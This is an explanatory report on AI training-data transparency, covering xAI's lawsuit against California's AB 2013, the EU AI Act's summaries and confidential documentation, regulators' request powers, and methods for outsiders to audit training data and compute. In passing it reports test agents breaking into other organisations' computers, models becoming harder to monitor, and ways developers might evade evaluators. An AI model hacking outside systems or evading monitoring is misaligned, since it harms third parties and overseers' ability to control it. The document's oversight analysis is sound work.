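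The tobacco lists were much closer to a recipe than AB 2013's summaries are. A rival could combine the order of ingredients with its own chemical analysis to recreate a brand. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be its data mixture, which California doesn't require developers to disclose. Texas demanded nearly the same lists as Massachusetts but barred their publication if they were trade secrets. The tobacco companies objected to public disclosure but complied with the Texas law without a challenge.

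xAI's claim that AB 2013 damages the value of its property is a conventional one. A court would weigh the economic harm, the purpose and nature of the law, and the company's reasonable expectations. xAI also argues more boldly that forced disclosure is an outright seizure, so no weighing is needed. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won that argument about trade secrets. It would require a direct link between the twelve topics and a specific secret, and a clue to the secret wouldn't be enough.

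### Can a state make a company speak?

xAI argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law.

| Level of review | What the state has to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate | A substantial interest, directly advanced by a rule no broader than necessary | Judge Bernal, in his March order |
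| Relaxed | A reasonable basis for requiring factual, uncontroversial information | California and its supporters on appeal |

xAI's best precedent is a 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It applied strict review to a Californian law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies. xAI also argues that AB 2013 discriminates between viewpoints because it exempts security and defence systems. Sokhansanj finds this weak, since an exemption based on what a system is for doesn't obviously favour any opinion.

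Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, which gets less protection, because the law gives people information about a product they may use. xAI had argued that no consumer could usefully judge a model from facts about its training data. According to PPC Land, Bernal found that this argument strained credulity, but he didn't yet have enough evidence to decide whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which isn't enough for an injunction. PPC Land judges that xAI came closest to success on this claim.

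Both sides have a reasonable point about consumers. xAI argues that people care how well a model performs, and that test results help them more than a list of datasets would. But test results can mislead if the questions were in the training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief from researchers and policy groups arguing that keeping training data secret can hide this problem, along with personal information and illegal material. A summary as general as OpenAI's would not reveal these things either, which makes California's case harder.

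xAI's third argument is that the law is too vague to obey. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports its complaint that developers can't tell whether naming "the Internet" as a source would be enough. In its motion xAI adds that a summary might need to be 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal noted that xAI itself uses the word "dataset" with no apparent difficulty. xAI also predicted that uncertainty would push companies to disclose too much. The summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest the opposite, perhaps because nobody has yet penalised a developer for a vague one.

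### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the rest of the case. In May 2026, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports, the company argued that "consumer curiosity" doesn't justify compelling speech. California replied in July that AB 2013 concerns facts that help people choose between products, or "classic commercial speech", in the words quoted by MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

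The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question because the law's list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force.

The ruling could affect many other laws. If the judges apply strict review to factual disclosures about AI, companies could challenge SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act on the same grounds. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the case for relaxed review of laws that require accurate information about commercial products, so long as they don't impose an undue burden. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, even intermediate review would give companies a stronger basis to sue and could delay legislation. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for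 Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, thinks the courts will probably favour the state. A ruling for xAI based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws.

### Everyone must publish, but how much?

xAI's motion describes what competitors would learn from xAI, but not what xAI would learn from them. AB 2013 applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google too. If source lists are as valuable as xAI claims, it would receive several in exchange for one. That should appeal to a company that entered the market later than most of its rivals, unless it believes that its data is better than theirs or has other reasons to keep its sources private.

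In practice the law hasn't led developers to exchange much information, because each one decides how detailed its own summary should be. Suppose one developer names 50 sources while its competitors name four broad categories. It has complied no more than they have, but it has given them more useful information than it got back, and it has given copyright owners a list to search. Although they all have to publish, giving more than the minimum detail still puts a developer at a disadvantage if the others don't, so a developer that expects its competitors to be vague will be vague as well.

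California could fix this by setting a higher minimum, at some legal risk. The state's lawyers defend AB 2013 partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to publish. Sokhansanj observes that xAI's trade-secret claim becomes much weaker if the attorney general accepts the existing summaries. Demanding more detail would strengthen the claim and make the law harder to defend in court.

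### Europe's longer form

The EU has tried to specify in advance how much detail developers must publish. Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for this summary that covers all stages of training.

| Subject | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
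|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Sources or owners | Names of the large ones |
| Web pages the developer collected | Sources or owners | Its crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for what types of content |
| User data | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer used it, with a general description |
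| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market |
| Amount of data | Number of data points, with ranges allowed | A broad band for each type of content |

Smaller companies can list fewer domains, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is less. Under the AI Act, summaries should take account of trade secrets, and the template does this mainly by requiring less detail about some sources than others. A developer doesn't have to name the publishers that licensed work to it. It can describe other private datasets in general terms if their use isn't publicly known.

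The size bands also reveal very little. One covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text, so it would include both GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, and Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion.

The list of domains is much more specific than anything California requires. A developer that had crawled 5 million domains would have to name 500,000 of them. Copyright owners could search the list for their own websites. Rivals would gain less, because the list wouldn't show how the developer filtered the pages or how often it used each one in training. Naming the models that generated synthetic data would also help alignment overseers look for faults inherited from them.

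Developers have had to fill in the form for new models since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. In that first year, OpenAI, Google and Mistral released models and described their training data in a few lines, which Open Future criticised. Open Future suggested that each company was waiting for another to go first. If so, the lack of a penalty gave them little reason to stop waiting.

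The maximum fine is now 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million. That could outweigh the value of keeping a list of domains from rivals, but might not outweigh the cost of copyright claims that the list made possible. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

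The EU's approach suits common web sources better than California's does, because a fixed form prevents each developer from choosing its own level of detail. Requiring the same uniform detail about data mixtures or filtering methods would force the leading developers to give up something valuable. Neither law requires those details, so companies can comply fully with both and still publish very little about how they turned their sources into a model.

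## Can a regulator be told what the public is not?

The EU's AI Act also requires developers to keep a confidential record of each general-purpose model. This record is much fuller than the public summary, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand to see it.

### One form, three readers

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta refused to sign but must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the Code's section on documentation. Signatories must record certain information when they put a model on the EU market, and keep earlier versions of the record for ten years after that.

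IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* is a copy of the form that developers can use for this. Ticks beside each entry show whether it is meant for the AI Office, for national authorities, or for companies that build products on the model. These are the main entries on data and compute:

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
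| Length of training | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Size of the training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Kinds of source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data, including any models that generated it | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
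| Cleaning and processing | General description | General description | General description |
| Stages of training, and what the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Companies that build on the model receive the entries meant for them without having to ask. The AI Office has to request information, and can request only what is strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office.

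Giving national authorities rounded figures limits the damage from a leak. If authorities in all 27 EU countries held the exact compute figure, and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^27, or about 24%. A leaked order of magnitude would be much less useful to a rival, because runs of 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 operations would both appear as 10^25.

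The AI Office can check the exact figures against each other. If a developer reports 400 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 400 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that would take about 690,000 chip-days. A developer that wanted to hide a run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 would have to falsify several entries so that they still agreed. The check is only approximate, since a model may read some text more than once or use only some of its weights at a time.

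The form requires less detail about anything that isn't a number. Its five descriptions of the data have a combined recommended length of only 1,400 words. It has no entry for the proportions of the data mixture, the overlap between training data and tests, or whether any reward depended on the model's written reasoning. A developer could complete the form honestly and still omit the facts that alignment overseers need most, so the AI Office would have to ask for them separately.

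### What the AI Office can demand

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to do this.

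*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, allows evaluators in these evaluations to get as much access as the developer's own employees, including to the weights and source code. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This matters because a developer that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them.

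The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. In the most serious cases, it can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). But the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor.

These powers may not cover unreleased models. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The strongest models are often in that category. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic was internally using a model stronger than any it had released.

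### Who may read the file?

The Act's confidentiality rule requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the rule favours companies, because just claiming confidentiality is often enough to obstruct access. The July regulation reduces this problem in cases that could lead to a fine. The Commission can make a company justify its claim for each document, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company doesn't. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object.

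A case file may also contain other companies' secrets. Suppose the Commission accuses one developer of monitoring its models poorly, and the evidence includes documents from a rival that monitors its own models better. The accused developer needs to see these documents to defend itself, but its engineers could learn the rival's methods from them.

The regulation therefore gives the developer only redacted copies of the documents cited against it. The developer names in advance a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who can read the full file, sometimes only at the Commission's premises. They can't work for the developer or tell it what the redacted passages contain. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional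 cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

In October the Commission published a draft of similar rules for some AI systems it supervises directly, such as products built by the same company as the underlying model. The consultation closed on 9 November, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

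Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. They included developers that hadn't published a training-data summary or had ignored informal requests. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety and security:

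- How do they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing the model?
- How much access do they give outside evaluators?
- What do they do with safety recommendations from outsiders?
- How do they monitor use of the model after release?

These questions are sensible, but as Virkkunen described them, they were mostly about how developers protect and supervise their models, not how they train them. An answer about evaluators' access could still help overseers by showing which developers let outsiders examine more than the finished product.

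The Commission then asked about the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. In October Virkkunen confirmed that both companies and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

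By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Of the reported questions, this is the closest to what alignment overseers need. A good answer would have to explain whether training had made the models' written reasoning less informative.

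The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the incidents as the first test of the Act's limits. If a developer successfully argues that the Act doesn't apply to a model still in testing, the AI Office could lose the power to ask about some of the most dangerous failures.

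### The American alternatives

The United States had a national reporting rule before the EU could enforce one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

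An executive order lets a president create a reporting duty quickly, but also lets the next president remove it just as quickly. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would also have fallen below the 2023 order's reporting threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires both public and confidential disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They can redact it to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This requirement covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's law does.

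SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the state how many operations they used to train a model or where the training data came from. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in that much about every 18 minutes.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

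*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a Senate bill, introduced in September by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. A draft House bill would instead block state laws on AI development for three years, which could suspend parts of the California and New York laws.

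In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier laboratories. An evaluator there might notice a change in training that nobody at the AI Office would think to ask about. But evaluators who spend months with a developer's staff may come to share their assumptions, so they should probably move between companies and report to someone who works outside them.

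### Does the regulator have enough experts?

The AI Office was adding 38 people when its powers took effect, about one for each company that received a request in August (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Christoph, who wrote in May, considered the office significantly under-resourced and cited a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

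Outside experts can help regulators. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 experts and a new lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office requests (EUR-Lex).

But requiring evaluators to be independent makes them harder to recruit. When the Commission appoints someone to evaluate a model, it has to consider any contracts they have had with a developer in the past 12 months. Many of the people who understand frontier training best have worked for the companies that do it. Paying more and accepting specialists who left the industry over a year ago would probably be better than relaxing the rule. The Commission can also save staff time by asking developers a few precise questions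 before a full evaluation, such as whether any reward depended on the written reasoning.

### What if the secrets leak?

A regulator that holds every developer's secrets is an attractive target for thieves, because a single break-in might expose ten companies' data mixtures instead of one. The regulator's employees may also later work for a company whose rivals they used to supervise.

A regulator can best protect a secret by not collecting it. The documentation form requires the size of the dataset but not the data, and evaluators can examine weights on the developer's computers without taking a copy. When officials need to see something as valuable as filtering code, they can read it in a secure room, as outside advisers may have to do with case files, and leave with only their conclusions.

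Confidential disclosure protects developers from competitors better than it protects them from lawsuits. A developer that names a pirated source in its documentation must keep that record for ten years, and a writer who sues could ask the court to order the developer to hand it over. Developers worried about copyright therefore have a reason to keep even their confidential descriptions vague.

### Must it take the company's word?

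Before August 2026 the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model, but that talks with Anthropic were more difficult. Those talks were about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of the model's hacking abilities. A Commission spokesman, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the EU would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began.

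The Commission can now compel access, but it still relies on companies to tell it what happened during training. Uuk describes an open letter in which policy groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, including those about compute use and test results.

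The Commission can fine a developer for a false answer even if it has broken no other rule. But a large fine is a weak deterrent if the developer doesn't expect to be caught. For example, a developer that could save $100 million by giving a false compute figure, and would be fined $900 million if caught, would still gain on average if the chance of being caught were below 10%.

| Chance that the Commission discovers the lie | Expected fine | Does lying pay? |
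|---|---|---|
| 5% | $45 million | Yes |
| 11% | $99 million | Barely |
| 30% | $270 million | No |

Whistleblowers can considerably raise the chance that a regulator catches a false figure, because dozens of employees may know the true one. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Such protection works best if employees know what their company told the regulator, since an engineer who never sees the documentation form can't tell that a number on it is wrong. A regulator could therefore require the people responsible for each training run to sign the form's entries for that run.

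### Who judges the regulator?

The public may not be able to tell whether a regulator has used confidential information well. The FDA, for example, had the full results of the antidepressant trials, while doctors read a selection that made the drugs look better. A regulator could overlook a serious problem or avoid confronting a powerful company, and outsiders would have no evidence of either.

The summer's incidents show how confusing this can be. On 31 July EU officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the incidents before making them public, according to Euronext. Yet *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Both accounts could be sincere if the Commission had kept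 the companies' warnings confidential and Benifei didn't know about them.

The Commission could publish more about its work without revealing secrets. It could name the companies it questions, which it refused to do in August, list the questions, and report whether each company answered in full and on time. It could also publish its conclusions, such as which compute thresholds a model had crossed or whether a developer had rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked.

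From 2027, California plans to publish yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports without naming the companies. Withholding names is less useful at the frontier, where there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one a summary describes. Anonymity also prevents customers from avoiding a company that handles incidents badly. Naming the company but withholding technical details would usually be more informative.

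The public still has to trust the people who reached the published conclusions. Members of the Scientific Panel who hadn't taken part in an investigation could check some of that work by reading a random sample of closed files in a secure room, then publishing how often they thought the evidence supported the AI Office's decision. If the sample included cases where the office had decided not to act, the reviewers might also notice when it had been too lenient.

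## Can outsiders check a developer's claims without receiving its secrets?

A regulator has to discover that a developer's figure is false before it can fine the developer for it. Outside researchers could help by testing the claim, and they don't necessarily need a copy of the model or its data. Medical researchers already analyse patients' records in secure workspaces and take away only their results.

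In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes an arrangement in which the developer keeps its model in the cloud and offers other people "controlled, arm's length interactions" with it, rather than handing it over. Shevlane aimed to prevent misuse, but the arrangement also protects trade secrets. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests giving researchers special logins with deeper access than customers have.

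### What each level of access reveals

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classify the kinds of access outsiders might get. The table combines their categories.

| Access | What the outsider can do | What an auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
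| Ordinary use | Send requests and read the answers | Failures that turn up in tests |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further | Dangerous abilities that the developer suppressed but didn't remove |
| Internal states | Read or change the calculations inside the model | Causes of a behaviour, and failures that ordinary tests miss |
| Training records | Read the methods, code and internal test results | Shortcuts the developer took, and which tests to run next |
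| Dataset queries | Ask questions about the training data | Test questions, pirated books or planted text |

Casper and colleagues use flattery, such as a model adjusting its answers to a user's politics, to show the limits of testing a model only by asking it questions. An auditor can find examples this way but can't rule the behavior out. With access to the model's internal states, the auditor can check whether it represents users as liberal or conservative. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that it won't adjust its answers to their politics.

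Some problems are visible only in the data. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor needs at least the access an ordinary user has, because using the model shows how the actual system behaves. A developer's documents could be incomplete or describe a different version.

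Missing records can also mislead researchers. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. After publishing, the researcher learned that the developer hadn't, which made the explanation irrelevant. Eight of the 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed complained that developers provided too little information about their models.

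Outside evaluators' access has improved slowly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could do no more than ordinary users. They propose four levels of audit, which differ greatly in what the auditor learns about training.

| Level | Length | Evidence about training | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
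| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements | Already possible |
| 2 | Months at least | Samples of training logs, compute records, parts of the training data | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | The training data, with proof of what the run used | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, with checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach level 1. At that level, an auditor can run limited tests of a model but has only "attestations about training processes", so it can't confirm what the developer says about its data or compute.

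### Checking a dataset without reading it

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many questions from a safety test appear in a developer's training data. The developer doesn't want to show anyone the data, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the questions. They could proceed as follows:

1. The developer runs the dataset through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, and gives the auditor the result. This string is the dataset's fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backward from it to the text.
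2. The developer loads the data onto a secure computer, which confirms that the fingerprint matches.
3. The auditor receives mock data, which has the same format as the real data but invented contents, and uses it to write a query.
4. The developer reviews the query program, but not the test questions, which the auditor supplies in encrypted form. It can object if the answer would reveal too much, much as a country can cover sensitive equipment during an arms inspection.
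5. The computer runs the query on the real data and releases only the agreed answer, such as "14 of the 200 questions appear".

The fingerprint stops the developer from swapping in a cleaner dataset after learning the question, but not from removing embarrassing files before taking the fingerprint.

Researchers have already tried the last three steps on training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator studied a private dataset without being allowed to read it. The evaluator learned the format from mock data, then wrote a query to run on the real data. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pile, published its own account of the pilot. The software, PySyft, is free and open-source. OpenMined designed the system around two servers and an air gap, a physical break in the network, so that private data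 never leaves the developer's premises.

Earlier pilots used data from social media. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how researchers in 2023 studied which videos Dailymotion's algorithm recommended, without seeing the underlying records. Because the researchers never received the data, neither side needed a lengthy legal review. LinkedIn let researchers query about 70 million rows of data about the posts at the top of users' feeds, according to OpenDP, a privacy software project that helped protect the answers.

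Two other pilots tested models rather than data, using secure enclaves. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read.

- OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a small test with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied a biology dataset.
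- OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, an auditing institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their questions or the model's answers.

The Gemini tests are the stronger evidence because they used a real commercial model. They also show that an evaluator can keep its test questions private, as it would need to when searching training data for those questions. But neither pilot involved a frontier developer's training data, which is much larger than a set of test questions and carries more legal risk.

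An auditor can also learn secrets by combining answers that are harmless on their own. If one query returns the number of documents in the dataset and another returns the number excluding a particular website, the difference is the number of documents the developer took from that site. To make this harder, a system can limit the number of queries or add a little random noise to each answer. Noise works less well for small groups, as OpenMined's founder, Andrew Trask, has acknowledged, because enough noise to hide a few people may also hide the result.

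### How many documents must an auditor see?

An auditor might instead ask to read a random sample of the data on the secure computer. If one document in 1,000 is of concern, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999^3,000). The chance falls quickly for rarer material.

| Share of documents that are of concern | Chance of finding one in 3,000 | Documents needed for a 95% chance |
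|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 3 million |

If one document in a million is of the kind auditors are looking for, a dataset of 10 billion contains 10,000 of them. Auditors reading documents at random, at a minute each, would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year, to have a 95% chance of finding one. They therefore need software that searches the whole dataset.

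Auditors can combine searching with sampling by running a program that flags suspect documents and then reading a random selection of them. Suppose a program searches about 10 billion documents and flags all 10,000 that are of concern, along with one in every 10,000 harmless ones. That would produce about a million false alarms, so roughly 1% of the flagged documents would be of concern. An auditor who read 300 flagged documents at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. This works only if the auditor knows what to look for. In one case, lists of numbers passed a preference for wolves from one model to another, and a search for animals would not have flagged them.

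A random sample also reveals the mix of data sources, which the developer wants to hide. With 3,000 documents, an auditor could estimate each source's share to within about two percentage points. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare harmful documents, however. To check for those, the auditor needs searches of the whole dataset, which the developer also has reason to prefer if they return only a count.

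### Proving that the data trained the model

Even a perfect search of a dataset is useless if the developer trained its model on different data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to test whether a model was trained on the data its developer claims. It builds on a broader framework that Shavit sketched the same year for checking whether large training runs follow agreed rules. That framework defined the problem of proving what happened in a run but didn't solve it.

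Their method uses the dataset's fingerprint to set the order in which the model reads the data, as well as its random starting weights. If the developer later claims to have used a different dataset, that dataset's fingerprint will imply a different order, which won't match the saved copies of the model. The auditor then makes two checks:

- **Memory.** A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just read, and this advantage fades as training continues. The auditor tests each saved copy on 1% of the text that the developer says came just before it. If the model shows no sign of having just read that text, the record is suspect.
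- **Repetition.** The auditor repeats suspicious stretches of training and checks whether the weights come out nearly the same. They won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

The memory check uses about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, or about $1.8 million for the $140 million run in the earlier example. For about $4 million more, the auditor could also repeat 29 of the run's 1,000 stretches, chosen at random. If the developer had tampered with 100 stretches, this would have a 95% chance of catching the tampering. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be about 3%, so rare tampering is as hard to find as rare documents.

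Choi and colleagues detected several kinds of fake training record, including one that joined two separate training runs. When they secretly added code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch of training, the memory check missed it, but an unusual jump in the weights revealed it. A developer could still hide a modest addition in a few places, so the method can't detect most copyright violations or text planted to create a backdoor.

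It also has three limitations that matter for frontier models:

- The main experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million weights and 8.8 billion tokens. A run of 10^26 operations would be about 15 million times larger.
- The auditor sees the data, the code and the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer that both sides trust, but left this for later work.
- It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data as it goes, so nobody can take a fingerprint beforehand.

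The last limitation is the most serious for alignment oversight, because overseers most need to know what post-training rewarded, and the proof doesn't work for that. The method is better suited to checking a developer's claims about pretraining.

It can also help verify compute. If the auditor confirms the model's size and the amount of training text, the rule of thumb gives the number of operations. But a proof about one run can't show that the developer didn't carry out another in secret. To rule that out, an auditor would have to account for all the developer's chips, and Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers who reveal missing ones.

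Newer work hasn't yet made these proofs practical for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues include "proof of training" only from their third level, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. They forecast that it would become feasible in early 2027, assuming that large investments began soon.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

For now, outsiders mostly get whatever access they can negotiate. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

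| Subject | What METR got | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits | OpenAI first planned two days |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board | METR had to ask OpenAI for data and couldn't search its systems |
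| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved | No access to the unreleased model behind most of the activity |
| Publication | A guaranteed right to describe the scope and terms | OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

METR also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the unreleased model either, because the company had shut it down after the incident.

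OpenAI normally hides its models' raw reasoning. METR read it in full but could publish only 30 excerpts word for word, and it paraphrased others. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100. This seems a reasonable compromise because METR could study the evidence without giving rivals much to train on.

METR also tested whether OpenAI had left anything out by choosing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the matching actions in the transcripts. The agents in those transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, though many transcripts had small gaps. Other auditors could use the same technique, since a company that hides something in one set of records may forget to hide it in another. METR still had to trust OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted.

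The investigation revealed much more about what OpenAI's agents did than about why their training had led them to do it. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model, citing intellectual property. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted investigations of serious incidents to examine how an AI's motives arose from its training.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

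Auditors may be lenient with companies they depend on. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

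These rules deal mainly with money, but access can create dependence too. METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it worried while editing its report about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to return wouldn't have to worry about that.

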